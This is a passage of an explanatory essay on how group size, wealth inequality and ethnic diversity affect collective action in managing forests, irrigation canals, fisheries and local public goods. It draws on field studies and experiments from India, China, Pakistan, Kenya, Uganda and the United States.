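| Households | Guard's wage, per household | Cost of exclusion, per household | Total per household |
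|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| 20 | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| 40 | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| 80 | 7.5 | 8 | 15.5 |
| 150 | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| 200 | 3 | 20 | 23 |

Only groups of between 37 and 163 households gain by hiring a guard. This result depends on how both costs vary with group size. If groups hired guards by the hour, at 7.5 per household whatever the group's size, ten households would pay only 8.5 each and the smallest groups would do best. If exclusion cost 4 per household at every size, the total cost per household would keep falling as the group grew, as expected for a good with high jointness of supply.

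Agrawal and Goyal compared this reasoning with the records of 28 councils, which had 10 to 175 households each. Contributions to guarding were highest in groups of 40 to 100 households, according to *The Problem of Institutional Fit* (Epstein, Apetrei and colleagues, 2024). But only three councils counted as large, so the evidence that contributions fall again in large groups is weak. Agrawal and Goyal also plotted collective action against group size without controlling for other differences between villages, according to *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2013).

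In an earlier study, *Group Size and Successful Collective Action*, Agrawal tried to explain why relatively large villages in Almora, a district of Kumaon, maintained forest councils more easily than small ones and protected their forests better. This finding is compatible with the later one if the large villages in Almora were still below the size at which exclusion becomes too expensive.

### Household patrols in a panda reserve

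Yang and colleagues tested for a peak with more data and statistical controls in the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, China. In 2001, the reserve began paying households to protect the forest from illegal logging. It assigned about 40,100 hectares to some 1,100 households in groups of 1 to 16, and the households could not choose their parcel or their partners. Each group decided how to patrol. If officials found illegal logging, every household in the group lost the same amount of pay, unless the group had reported the culprit.

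In a survey of 156 households, those in groups of eight or nine patrolled most, at 9.2 working days per household a year. On 151 parcels mapped by satellite, forest cover grew most between 2001 and 2007, by 15.8 per cent, where nine households looked after the parcel. With the other variables at their averages, the published coefficients imply a gain in forest cover of about 10 per cent for a single household, 13 per cent for a group of four and 10 per cent for a group of sixteen.

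These estimates come from a parabola, which has to rise and fall symmetrically around its peak. Yang and colleagues checked that the bend did not depend on the two parcels with 15 and 16 households, but a group of nine is not clearly better than one of seven or eleven. Effort per household and total effort per parcel can also peak at different group sizes. Nine households working 9.2 days each would work 83 days in total, which twelve households would match at about 7 days each.

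The reserve had given larger groups more distant parcels and slightly higher pay, which might explain the pattern. Yang and colleagues argued that neither distance nor pay could produce a peak in effort, because both had a linear relationship with it.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the peak, using 113 households in groups of two or more. They estimated that each additional household raised the probability that a member would free ride by 15 per cent. It also made the group 10 per cent more likely to punish free riders, and punishment cut free riding by 52 per cent. Multiplying the last two figures gives a reduction of about 5 per cent, so the extra enforcement cancels only about a third of the extra free riding. Because this proportion is the same at every group size, these estimates alone do not produce a peak, which would require the balance between the two effects to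 change as groups grow. They suggest that it does, but their path analysis did not estimate how.

A household's effort is also an imperfect measure of how well it protects the forest. Households with strong ties to local leaders spent 54 per cent less labour on patrols than households with weak ties. Yang and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured the well-connected households. They think people were less willing to log illegally in those households' parcels, so the parcels needed less patrolling.

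### Irrigation systems and other forests

The curvilinear hypothesis is that cooperation first rises and then falls with group size. Robert Wade described something like it in *Village Republics* (1988), his study of canal-irrigated villages in South India, some of which employed their own field guards and people to distribute water. He thought smaller groups were generally more likely to succeed, down to a minimum size below which a group could not do anything useful. Yang and colleagues count him among those who described such a curve without measuring it.

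Two studies of irrigation systems found no statistically significant relationship between how well a system performed and either its number of users or the area of land it irrigated. Tang's *Institutions and Collective Action* (1992) compared farmer-run systems with between 7 and 300 users, and Lam's *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (1998) covered systems with up to 475.

Several researchers who studied forests found that larger groups did better. Heltberg's *Determinants and impact of local institutions for common resource management* (2001) used data from 37 villages in and around a protected area in Rajasthan, India, and found that collective action was more likely in villages with more people. It was less likely in villages that already had experience of local resource management institutions, which is hard to explain. Heltberg also found that these institutions helped but were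 probably too weak to stop the forest from deteriorating, so a village could count as a success for organising while its forest got worse.

In *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action* (2004), Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom tried to explain these disagreements by reviewing work from the International Forestry Resources and Institutions (IFRI) network, whose researchers collect data on forests, their users and the users' rules in many countries. They concluded that group size had a non-linear relationship with at least some forms of collective action, and that its effect depended on a group's institutions. They also found that researchers had defined the main concepts differently. In her 2005 book *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Ostrom urged researchers to concentrate on the curvilinear hypothesis.

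### Larger samples since 2020

The IFRI database now covers more than 500 forests and 800 user groups in fifteen countries. In *Drivers of compliance monitoring in forest commons* (2021), Epstein and colleagues used 177 of these groups to study which ones check whether their members obey the rules. They used boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that builds a series of simple yes-or-no classifications, each correcting the errors of those before it. This method can detect curves and thresholds that a researcher did not think to look for.

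Monitoring was strongly related to three of the fifteen possible influences they compared: whether local people had made the rules, the group's distance from a market, and group size. Larger groups were more likely to monitor. Strong local leadership mattered most in small groups near markets, which suggests that a good leader can make up for some of the disadvantages of being small. The team added that the mechanisms behind these patterns still needed testing.

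This result does not contradict Agrawal and Goyal's, because the two studies measure different things. Epstein and colleagues distinguish monitoring by the users themselves, which becomes more likely as groups grow, from contributions to a hired guard, which peak at intermediate sizes. A village of 300 households may easily get a few people to patrol but struggle to collect money from everyone.

Monitoring also does not guarantee a healthy forest. In a 2024 study of 176 forest commons, Epstein and colleagues found that the conditions under which users made their own rules differed from the conditions under which such rules were associated with a forest in good condition. They counted a forest as successful if its vegetation and range of species were at least typical of its ecological zone, a subjective rating. The data date from 1993 to 2011, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge well-known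 weaknesses in how the database's researchers chose and measured some cases. They therefore present their results as hypotheses to test on newer data.

For irrigation, Epstein and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vallury and others of village reservoirs in South India. It examined Ostrom's "design principles", features she found in long-lasting commons, such as clear boundaries and penalties that start small and increase. Groups that followed the principles were more likely to succeed if the community was small and its reservoir was small for the number of people it served. Size therefore affected how well the rules worked, which a study of only the average effect of size would not show.

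None of these researchers assigned people to groups at random. In 2013, Yang and colleagues knew of no randomised field experiment on resource management of this kind. *Group size and collective action*, a project description from the IGC, a development-economics research centre, likewise says there is little robust evidence. The project set out to measure the causal effect of group size in a programme that provides safe drinking water in rural Bangladesh.

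### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure group size. Heltberg used the village's population, Tang and Lam used the number of irrigators and the area of their land, and Yang and colleagues used the number of households responsible for a parcel. The same village can therefore be a large group in one study and a small one in another. Researchers also define success differently, as having an organisation, doing more work per household or having more trees.

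Group size is also usually tied to the size of the resource. Suppose 20 households share 50 hectares of forest. A group of 100 households with 250 hectares has the same amount of forest per household but a much larger area to guard, while a group of 100 with the same 50 hectares has a fifth as much forest per household. This is similar to the difference between holding the marginal per capita return fixed and holding the group's total return fixed. Field researchers have to use existing villages, and they need many of them to separate the effects of group size and resource size.

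A third problem is that researchers mostly observe groups that have survived. Suppose small groups can maintain a canal with or without a good leader, but large groups need one, and half of all groups have a good leader. Half the large groups then fail, and a researcher who surveys only working canals will find large groups doing as well as small ones and may conclude that size makes no difference. Success can also increase size, if people join a group because it manages its forest well. The Wolong study avoids much of this problem because the authorities formed the groups and households could not choose which one to join.

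Even with perfect data, the range of group sizes in a sample can determine whether size appears to help, hurt or have no effect. In the guard example, the cost per household falls between 20 and 80 households and rises between 80 and 200, and groups of 40 and 150 face the same cost. Three researchers who each made one of these comparisons could correctly report three different effects of size in their villages. Because the curvilinear hypothesis can fit all three results, it is hard to refute unless researchers can say beforehand roughly where the peak should be.

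### Why the best size differs from place to place

The location of the peak depends on local costs. If the guard in the example charged 900 instead of 600, only groups of 69 to 131 households would hire one, and a group of 40, which could afford a guard at 600, would go without. At 300, groups of 17 to 183 would hire one. The cost per household would be lowest with 55 households at a wage of 300, 77 at 600 and 95 at 900.

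Results peaked at nine households in Wolong and at 40 to 100 in Kumaon because the groups had different tasks. Households in Wolong patrol the forest themselves, so they don't need to collect a guard's minimum wage, and the reserve pays them and inspects their work. If nine households had to hire the guard in the example, each would pay about 67 for a benefit of 20. Yang and colleagues warn that Wolong had unusually plentiful resources because of its pandas, and that kinship and leadership strongly affected what its households did. They expect the best size to differ elsewhere.

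Changing how a group is organised may also work better than changing its size. If four villages of 20 households shared a guard but each kept out its own rule-breakers, each household would pay 7.5 towards the wage and 2 for exclusion. The total of 9.5 is well below the 15.5 each would pay in a single group of 80, but the four villages would have to agree on how to share the guard's time.

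## Field studies of wealth inequality among irrigators, forest users and fishers

Larger groups are often more unequal, so some of what researchers attribute to size may come from inequality. Khwaja (2009), in *Can good projects succeed in bad communities?*, came to this view after studying 99 villages in northern Pakistan. Once he accounted for unequal landholdings and social divisions, the number of households made no difference to how well a village looked after its canals and roads.

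In theory, inequality can either help or hinder cooperation. A user with a large share of the benefit may pay for upkeep that nobody else would provide, but a rule that suits small users may place too great a burden on large ones.

Many field researchers measure inequality in land with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. Two farms of 70 and 30 hectares have a Gini of 0.2. If one of ten farms holds 60 per cent of the land and the other nine are equal in size, the Gini is 0.5, so a village with the kind of large landowner Olson described is very unequal.

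### Canals in India, Mexico and Nepal

Bardhan (2000), in *Water Community*, surveyed villages in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu and found less cooperation over irrigation where land was more unequally distributed, where groups were larger, and where villages had closer links to towns. According to *Unequal Irrigators* (Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson, 2002), the survey covered 48 villages, with an average of 53 households and about a third of a hectare of irrigated land per household. It also found that villages with a higher Gini coefficient had worse-maintained canals, but their farmers broke water-sharing rules about as often as farmers elsewhere.

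Conflict over water was most common at moderate levels of inequality. Small farmers in the most unequal villages may be afraid to challenge a dominant landowner, so the lower level of conflict there is not necessarily a sign of cooperation.

Dayton-Johnson (2000), in *Determinants of collective action on the local commons*, studied 54 small, farmer-run irrigation systems in the Mexican state of Guanajuato, with an average of 123 households each. He measured maintenance by whether the canal banks had kept their shape, whether the field intakes were in good repair and how well farmers controlled leaks. On two of these three measures, inequality appeared to have a strongly positive direct effect. But unequal systems were also more likely to divide the water in proportion to land instead of equally, and systems that did so had worse maintenance. According to Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson, the combined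 effect of inequality was negative.

In Tamil Nadu, unequal villages were more likely to divide maintenance work in proportion to landholdings, a rule associated with better cooperation. An example shows why the two rules might have opposite effects. Suppose two farmers own 70 and 30 hectares. The canal's water is worth as much to them as 100 days of work, and cleaning the canal takes 60 days.

| Water divided | Work divided | Net gain of the larger farmer | Net gain of the smaller farmer |
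|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | Equally | 20 | 20 |
| By land | Equally | 40 | 0 |
| By land | By land | 28 | 12 |
| Equally | By land | 8 | 32 |

In the second row, the smaller farmer works 30 days for water worth 30, so has no reason to turn up. Dividing the work by land, like the water, gives both farmers a reason to take part. Ostrom observed that users who manage a commons successfully tend to contribute in proportion to what they receive. A village's inequality may therefore matter less than whether its farmers divide water and work by the same rule.

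Tang and Lam both found that irrigation systems with more unequal incomes performed worse, though neither found a significant effect of group size. Tang could judge income differences in 27 of the systems he compared. Users followed the rules and maintained the canals well in 89 per cent of the systems with small differences, 75 per cent of those with moderate differences and 17 per cent of those with large ones. Judging by these percentages, only six systems had large differences, and one of them performed well. In Lam's data on 127 systems in Nepal, farmers had lower yields and less reliable water where incomes were highly unequal, but the canals were in no worse physical condition.

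Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson concluded that inequality usually harms cooperation among irrigators or makes no difference, so Olson's effect does not predominate. They explain that it could appear in a place like Pul Eliya, a village in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), where each farmer had a duty to clean a length of canal in proportion to his land. A large landowner there might clean his long stretch even if nobody else did any work, because his benefit would also be large. In many systems, though, the length of canal that crosses a farm has little to do with the farm's size, so the owner with the most to gain cannot do most of the work just by looking after his own stretch.

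They also warned that their conclusion might not apply to agreements between states, such as climate treaties, in which a disproportionately powerful member might make cooperation easier.

### The U-shaped result in northern Pakistan

Khwaja studied 132 projects in villages in Baltistan, a mountainous region where floods and frost soon damage anything people do not repair. The projects included irrigation channels, link roads, flood walls and small hydroelectric plants. The government or a non-governmental organisation (NGO) had helped build them, but each village was solely responsible for upkeep. Engineers and villagers assessed each project's physical condition, how much of its purpose it still served and how much of the necessary maintenance people were doing. The three scores averaged about 68 out of 100.

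Khwaja found that maintenance was best in villages where land was distributed either very equally or very unequally. Raising the Gini from 0 to 0.1 lowered the predicted maintenance score by 22 points, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the score by 15. These effects are large, but they describe unusual villages. The table uses his estimates to compare villages across the range of his sample.

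| Gini coefficient of land | Predicted score, compared with the lowest point of the curve |
|---|---|
| 0.08 (most equal village) | 20 points higher |
| 0.20 | 4 points higher |
| 0.29 | – |
| 0.40 | 5 points higher |
| 0.52 (most unequal village) | 24 points higher |

The average village had a Gini of 0.28, almost exactly at the lowest point. Only about one village in ten was above 0.4, where Olson's effect would be large enough to notice. The estimates behind the table are significant only at the 10 per cent level. They are reasonable evidence that moderate inequality does not help, but weak evidence that extreme inequality does.

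Khwaja also measured how unequally each project's benefits were distributed, using, for example, the land a channel watered or the number of trips each household made on a road. A third of the villages had two suitable projects. By comparing these pairs, he could remove the influence of everything the two projects had in common, such as the village's wealth, its traditions and how much people trusted one another.

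Khwaja also found a U shape here. Raising the Gini of benefits from 0 to 0.1 lowered the maintenance score by 24 points, but the score began to rise again at a Gini of only 0.14. Ten farms would reach that level if one received 24 per cent of the benefit and the others shared the rest equally. Khwaja thought that when inequality first rises, people who gain a larger share do not increase their work enough to make up for what the others stop doing, but that at higher inequality the main beneficiaries find it worthwhile to hire labourers. He noted that 0.14 is too low for one household to have taken over a project, and suggested that several large beneficiaries might act together.

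In support of this explanation, households that ranked themselves higher for benefits also ranked themselves higher for maintenance costs, and the relationship was twice as strong in projects with a Gini above 0.14. But the exact curve is doubtful, because it implies that raising the Gini from 0.4 to 0.5 would add 80 points to a score that runs from about 0 to 100. Khwaja also estimated it from only 64 projects, along with the effects of about a dozen other variables. When he used all 132 projects without comparing pairs, raising the Gini from 0 to 0.1 lowered the score by only 8.5 points, and the curve did not turn upwards until the Gini was above 0.5. He preferred the paired comparison because more capable villages seemed to take on more difficult projects, which would distort a comparison between villages.

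A second study from Pakistan, by Mansuri (2012), found that inequality had less of an effect. The World Bank's *Localizing Development* reports that after she controlled for the support projects received from an NGO, inequality made little difference to maintenance, though it had a different effect on construction quality.

### What project design can do for unequal villages

The condition of Khwaja's projects varied as much within villages as between them, so differences between villages could not explain all of the variation. Some of it came from how demanding a project was. He gave each project one point if it needed more cash than local labour and materials, one if the village had little experience with that kind of project, and one if it needed skilled workers or spare parts. Each point on this scale lowered maintenance by about 9 points in villages where land was relatively equal and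 by about 20 in the others.

Reluctance to contribute cash seemed to come from a lack of trust rather than poverty. In one village, a shared irrigation pump failed because members would not pay to run it. They were well off, and some successfully ran their own pumps. But they could not tell whether the money was being spent on repairs, whereas anyone can see whether a neighbour has turned up to dig.

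Villages also did better when they extended something they already maintained than when they started something new, and this mattered much more where land was unequally distributed. Khwaja calculated that the best-designed project in the village with the worst record would be in about the same condition as the worst-designed project in the village with the best record. He describes the estimates for unequal villages, which come from the same 64 projects, as tentative.

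### Forests in the Himalayas

Varughese and Ostrom (2001), in *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action*, studied 18 groups of forest users in Nepal and found that differences among members did not strongly predict how much the groups acted collectively. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report that groups with larger wealth gaps were slightly less active. With 18 groups, a correlation must exceed about 0.47 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

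Varughese and Ostrom argued that groups can overcome differences with well-designed rules, as long as the people who control the rules gain from improving them. Some of the Nepali groups had created several kinds of membership with different rights and duties. A household that needed little from the forest could take on fewer duties instead of opposing a rule that treated everyone the same.

Naidu (2005), in *Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources*, distinguished wealth from interest in the forest. She collected data from 54 communities in Himachal Pradesh, in northern India, where every household had the same right to use the forest regardless of what it owned. Households took mainly firewood, fodder and other goods for their own use, so a large landowner did not necessarily benefit more from the forest than a poor neighbour, and might need it less.

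She combined six features of forest management into an index of cooperation, including how many households came to meetings and whether the community planted trees, fought fires and enforced its rules. To measure inequality, she sorted households into those with less than 1 acre, those with 1 to 2.5 acres and those with more. Her index of wealth differences is 0 if all households are in the same category and 1 if half are in the lowest and half in the highest.

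Cooperation was highest when the wealth index was 0.36, the value for a community where, for example, nine-tenths of households have less than an acre and one-tenth have more than 2.5 acres. Predicted cooperation at this value was 0.6 standard deviations higher than in a community with no differences in land. In the most divided community, where the index was 0.92, it was 1.4 standard deviations lower than at the peak. Naidu suggested that in very unequal villages many households are too poor to give up paid work for unpaid work in the forest.

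She also found less cooperation in communities with large differences in both land and dependence on the forest. She argues that the people who most needed the forest lacked the means to do much for it, while those with the means had little reason to. The finding is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The effect of wealth differences was not statistically significant when she instead measured people's interest in the forest by the variety of their jobs outside it.

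Average dependence on the forest was a better predictor. Cooperation was about 0.7 standard deviations higher in communities where dependence was one standard deviation greater. Naidu concluded that when wealth and need don't go together, Olson's "great" member, who bears a disproportionate share of the burden, may be a poor person who depends heavily on the forest.

Naidu's curve is the reverse of Khwaja's, with cooperation most successful at moderate inequality. She reports that Molinas (1998) found the same pattern in 104 peasant cooperatives in Paraguay. Molinas argued that in very equal communities nobody has a special reason to start organising, and that in very unequal ones the rich may oppose cooperation and the poor often leave to find seasonal work.

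The difference between Khwaja's result and Naidu's may come from what each measured. Khwaja scored how well a project was kept up, and a rich household can improve that on its own by paying labourers. Naidu's index depends partly on the share of households that come to meetings. A landowner who paid for all the forest's protection could not raise that share, but could raise other parts of the index, which record only whether a community does such work. The two inequality measures also differ, so 0.36 on Naidu's is not comparable with a Gini of 0.36.

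Regmi (2007), in *The Role of Group Heterogeneity in Collective Action*, compared irrigation systems and forests in Nepal and did detailed case studies in places where the same people used both. He found that wealth differences may have opposite effects on the two resources. The condition of a resource depended more on whether its users could enforce their rules than on differences among the users.

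### Texas shrimpers and users who can leave

In the South Texas shrimp fishery that Johnson and Libecap described in 1982, some fishers were much more productive than others. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson explain that a uniform quota, the only practical kind, would have restricted the best fishers most, giving them reason to oppose it.

Suppose nine shrimpers land 100 kilograms a day each and a tenth shrimper lands 200. Each works 100 days a year, and a day at sea costs the equivalent of 75 kilograms of shrimp. After costs, the nine make 2.5 tonnes each and the tenth makes 12.5. Suppose also that cutting the total catch by a fifth makes shrimp so plentiful that everybody's daily catch doubles. With the same quota for everyone, the nine make 5.5 tonnes each, but the tenth shrimper's income falls to about 7.2. If each instead cuts their own catch by a fifth, the nine make 5 tonnes each and the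 tenth makes 13, so all ten gain.

The other nine fishers could also accept the uniform quota and pay the best fisher for the loss, since together they gain 27 tonnes and the best fisher loses a little over 5. Johnson and Libecap found both solutions impractical to administer. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson presume that individual quotas and payments would have been too hard to monitor and enforce. The Texas study describes one fishery and a model based on it, so it explains how inequality can block an agreement but not how often it does.

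Wealthy users may also lose interest because they can go elsewhere. Small-scale fishers depend on nearby waters, while industrial fleets can exhaust one fishing ground and move to another. In Mali and Mauritania, the owners of large herds, who usually lived elsewhere, cared much less than small herders about local arrangements to prevent overgrazing. In western Rajasthan, large landowners who could grow or buy fodder took little interest in the remaining common pastures.

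Wealth can reduce an irrigator's stake in a shared water system. *Designing collective action* draws on a study that followed 213 farming households in six villages in Tamil Nadu from 1979–80 to 2005–06. Richer farmers could drill their own bore wells, and the state supplied free electricity for pumping, so these farmers had less reason to seek a joint solution to water shortages. Olson's effect requires the richest user to have the largest stake in the shared resource, so a canal in such a village may have a very large landowner and still have nobody willing to pay for it.

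### Separating inequality from what accompanies it

Tang's comparison of percentages cannot show that unequal incomes caused poor performance, because the unequal systems may have differed in other ways. Lam, Bardhan and Naidu used regressions to adjust for differences they had measured, such as the type of forest or links to a town. Differences they did not measure could still have affected their results, such as an old feud that made people both less cooperative and more likely to divide land unequally.

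Cooperation could also affect inequality. A well-run canal, for example, might make some farmers rich enough to buy out their neighbours. This is unlikely in Guanajuato, Baltistan and Himachal Pradesh, where people rarely bought or sold land. In Guanajuato and Baltistan, land reform had also fixed who owned what. A fixed distribution rules out this reverse effect, but it does not explain why land was more unequal in some villages to begin with.

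Khwaja's comparison of paired projects in the same village comes closest to isolating the effect of inequality, since a feud or a tradition of mutual help would affect both projects. But both projects also share the village's land distribution, so the pairs can be used to measure only the effect of unequal benefits from a project. The result for land depends on comparing different villages. None of these researchers could assign land at random, as experimenters assign tokens.

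Controlling for more variables can be misleading. In Mexico, inequality affected maintenance partly by changing how farmers divided the water. Comparing only systems with the same water rules removes that part of the effect and may lead a researcher to conclude that inequality helps. The combined effect is what matters when deciding whether to redistribute land. Designing rules for a village whose landholdings will not change requires separate estimates of the effect through the water rules and the remaining effect.

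Studies of inequality, like those of group size, may miss groups that failed. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson point out that this may make the farmer-run systems in Tang's sample look better at handling social divisions than they are, because badly run farmer systems can disappear while government agencies keep theirs going. Naidu left conflict-ridden communities out of the list from which she drew her sample, so if inequality causes some communities to break down in conflict, her results understate the harm.

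## Ethnic, cultural and ideological diversity

Households with equal amounts of land can still differ in language, religion, caste or political belief. Since the late 1990s, many economists and political scientists have argued that ethnically diverse places provide fewer public goods. Most of their evidence comes from towns and villages that pay for roads, schools and wells, and much less comes from people who share a forest or fishery.

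Researchers usually measure diversity by fractionalisation, the probability that two people picked at random belong to different groups. It equals one minus the sum of the squared group shares. A population split into groups of 60, 30 and 10 per cent has a fractionalisation of 0.54 and an effective number of groups of about 2.2.

### American cities and Kenyan villages

*Public Goods and Ethnic Divisions* (Alesina, Baqir and Easterly, 1999) compared the budgets of 1,020 US cities, using the census's racial categories to measure diversity. The average city had a fractionalisation of 0.29. The table compares a city at that average with one where everybody belongs to the same group, using the paper's estimates, which adjust for income, population, education, income inequality and age.

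| Spending | Average share of the city's budget | Difference in the city with average diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 11% | 2.4 points lower |
| Sewers and rubbish collection | 13% | 2.3 points lower |
| Police | 16% | 2.9 points higher |
| Fire protection | 9% | No significant difference |

In metropolitan areas and urban counties, the share of spending on schools was also lower where diversity was greater. But diverse places did not spend less overall, and the same estimates imply that the average city spent about $92 more per resident than a city with a single group would, while spending $11 less on roads. Alesina and colleagues suspected that the extra money went partly to patronage, meaning jobs and payments for particular groups, though they had no direct evidence.

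Miguel and Gugerty (2004), in *Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya*, studied school funding in the western Kenyan districts of Busia and Teso, where contributions were partly voluntary. Parents paid for classrooms, desks and books through school fees and harambees, public fundraising events at which people pledge money in front of their neighbours. Across 84 primary schools, local funding per pupil was about 20 per cent lower in areas of average ethnic diversity than in areas with one ethnic group. Almost all of the shortfall was in the money raised at harambees.

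They also examined 667 community wells, only 57 per cent of which had normal water flow. A well was 6 percentage points less likely to work in an area of average diversity than in a homogeneous one, although this result was less robust than the result for schools.

Migration is less likely to bias the Kenyan study than the American one. Americans move house often, so the people who live in diverse cities may differ from other Americans in ways that affect public spending. In western Kenya, ethnic groups established their land claims in the 1800s and have mostly stayed there. Parents can still choose between nearby schools, and good schools attract pupils from further away, which makes those schools more diverse. Miguel and Gugerty therefore measured the diversity of the area around each school instead of that of its pupils.

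### Three explanations

One explanation is that groups want different public goods. In Alesina and colleagues' model, residents vote first on how much to spend and then on the type of good. They know the median voter's preferred type will win, so those who prefer a very different type vote for low taxes.

Suppose spending g per head on schools is worth 20 × √g × (1 − d) to a resident, where d is the distance between the kind of schools the resident wants and the kind the town will choose. A resident with d = 0 wants to spend 100, one with d = 0.2 wants 64, and one with d = 0.5 wants 25. The town votes for the amount preferred by the resident with the median d. In Oakland, California, in the 1990s, black, Hispanic, Asian and white parents disagreed over which children's language needs the schools should pay for. If all four groups dislike the compromise, the model predicts low spending on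 schools.

A second explanation is that people value a good less when members of other groups use it. This seems to fit the American results better than differences in taste do. White residents were the majority in 92 per cent of the cities, and the results hardly changed when Alesina and colleagues excluded the other cities. If white residents in these cities agreed on the kind of roads they wanted, they would get them, the middle distance would be zero, and a growing minority would not affect the vote. The model can therefore explain the decline only if white residents also disagreed among themselves, whereas a majority unwilling to pay for roads that other groups use would cause it directly.

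The third explanation concerns sanctions, the informal penalties that deter free riding. Miguel and Gugerty argue that only relatives and members of the same ethnic group can shame a free rider or withhold help. Ten of the twelve headmasters they interviewed regularly read out the names of parents who were late with payments. One of them had trouble raising money from the Luo minority at his mostly Luhya school, though he reported no bad feelings between the two groups.

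School committee minutes support this explanation. Committees in areas of average diversity threatened 31 per cent fewer sanctions against parents than committees in areas with one ethnic group, but recorded about as much routine business, so poor record-keeping is unlikely to explain the difference. The sanctions explanation also fits the difference between harambees and fees, because neighbours can see who gives at a harambee. But a community that cares little about its school might both raise less money and threaten fewer parents, and Miguel and Gugerty acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

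### Separating the explanations in Kampala

In *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007) designed a separate test for each explanation. They recruited 300 randomly selected residents of a poor, ethnically mixed part of Kampala, Uganda, where drainage, rubbish collection and security depended on voluntary contributions.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
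|---|---|---|
| Groups want different goods | Survey on which services matter most and how to provide them | Opinions barely differed between groups |
| People care more about their own group | Divide 1,000 shillings between oneself and two strangers, anonymously | People gave their own group no more than others |
| Members of a group work better together | Solve a puzzle with a partner hidden behind a low screen | 48% of same-group pairs and 38% of mixed pairs succeeded, a difference that could be chance |
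| Members of a group can find one another | Track down a stranger from a name, a photograph and a district | 43% succeeded within their group and 28% outside it |
| People expect their own group to enforce cooperation | Divide the 1,000 shillings again, with the recipients able to see who is giving | Selfish players gave 23 to 52 shillings more to each member of their own group |

The result in the last row depends on a comparison with the second row. "Selfish" players were the 40 per cent who always kept as much as they could in a separate version of the game. They treated everyone alike when they were anonymous but favoured their own group when recipients could see them. Habyarimana and colleagues infer that these players feared breaking a rule that their group enforces, since players moved by affection for their group would have favoured it in the anonymous game too.

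They then tested cooperation directly in a two-player public-goods game with a marginal per capita return of 0.75. People were 18 percentage points more likely to contribute when their partner belonged to their own group, and selfish players again accounted for most of the difference.

In another version, a third player could pay to take away a free rider's earnings. Contributions rose from 56 to 62 per cent, and people now contributed as often with partners from other groups as with their own. Among enforcers who were not selfish, 58 per cent punished a free rider when all three players belonged to one group, compared with 35 per cent in mixed groups.

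The threat of punishment worked no better within a group than between groups, contrary to what Habyarimana and colleagues had expected. A visible enforcer may have replaced the pressure that people otherwise feel only from their own group. If so, mixed neighbourhoods could close the gap by making contributions public and giving someone the authority to act on them. Habyarimana and colleagues similarly recommend more contact and a freer flow of information between groups instead of separation.

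The experiments have limits. The difference in finding strangers is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the sharing game included no punishment, so players' fear of punishment is an inference. The survey asked which services residents thought most pressing, and groups might have disagreed more had it asked about the language of schooling. All the players came from one diverse neighbourhood, so the experiments cannot measure how much of the gap between diverse and uniform places is due to weak sanctions.

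### Doubts about the diversity effect

Gisselquist, Leiderer and Niño-Zarazúa (2016), in *Ethnic Heterogeneity and Public Goods Provision in Zambia*, question whether ethnic diversity has a general effect on public goods provision. They found that people in more diverse Zambian districts did better on some measures of welfare related to public services. They also argue that researchers have wrongly treated comparisons between countries and comparisons within them as evidence for the same claim. Gerring and colleagues (2015) studied 36 developing countries and found worse health, education and wealth in more diverse countries, but better results in more diverse areas within countries.

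Zambia's central government sets most local budgets, so a district's diversity has little direct influence on its funding. Diversity could still affect how people use their schools and clinics. The positive association might also arise because people from many groups move to places with good services. Kenya's stable settlement pattern helped to avoid this problem.

The American evidence is also weaker than it first appears. When Alesina and colleagues compared only metropolitan areas within the same state, the effect on the education share halved and was no longer statistically significant, though the effects on roads and sewers remained. When they followed counties from 1960 to 1990, the effects on education and roads disappeared after they adjusted for other changes. That test was weak because the typical county's diversity changed by only 0.04 over the thirty years. Gisselquist (2014)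 analysed the same data and found that diverse places spent more on education per child.

Wimmer (2015) accepts that diverse countries provide fewer public goods but argues that diversity is not the cause. In his account, countries that historically had weak states, partly because of their terrain, climate and sparse population, inherited both many ethnic groups and poor public services. This could explain differences between countries, but it cannot easily explain why two Kenyan schools in neighbouring areas, under the same government, raise different amounts of money.

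Other researchers think that the kind of division matters more than the number of groups. Baldwin and Huber (2010) compared 46 countries and found that income gaps between ethnic groups predicted poor provision of public goods better than cultural differences did. Suppose two countries each have two equal-sized ethnic groups, and in each country half the people earn 10 and half earn 30. In the first country, half of each group is rich, while in the second, all the rich belong to one group. Fractionalisation is 0.5 and overall inequality is the same in both, but only in the second would taxing the rich to fund schools for the poor move money from one group to the other.

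National politics can also make a division more or less important. Gisselquist and colleagues cite a comparison by Miguel (2004), in which diversity was associated with poorer local services in Kenya but not in Tanzania, where national identity was stronger. Past dealings between groups may have a similar effect. Artiles (2026), in *Ethnic Diversity, Historical Economic Exchange, and Development*, found that people in Andean Peru were more open towards other groups in places where groups had once exchanged crops to their mutual benefit. These places also sustained more cooperation and local trade in the long run.

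### Diversity and rank among people who share a resource

Differences between resource users matter less when they badly need to cooperate. Miguel and Gugerty report Robert Wade's finding that socially mixed farming communities in India were more likely to organise effectively when a lack of irrigation put their crops at greater risk. In northern Pakistan, Khwaja found that part of the harm from social divisions arose because mixed villages divided project benefits, such as money and water, more unequally.

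Fractionalisation also does not measure rank. A village split equally between a landowning caste and the labourers it employs scores 0.5, as does a village split equally between two castes of similar standing. In field experiments with people from different ethnic groups in South India, Waring and Bell (2013) found that dominance by one group damaged cooperation more than diversity itself did. Researchers who record only the number and size of groups may therefore attribute harm caused by hierarchy to diversity.

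### Disagreement about what a resource is for

Users who share an ethnicity or are equally rich may still disagree about the purpose of a shared resource. Some may see a forest as a source of timber and others as a sacred place. This is harder to settle than a dispute over shares, because a rule that limits cutting to a sustainable level still allows too much for those who want none.

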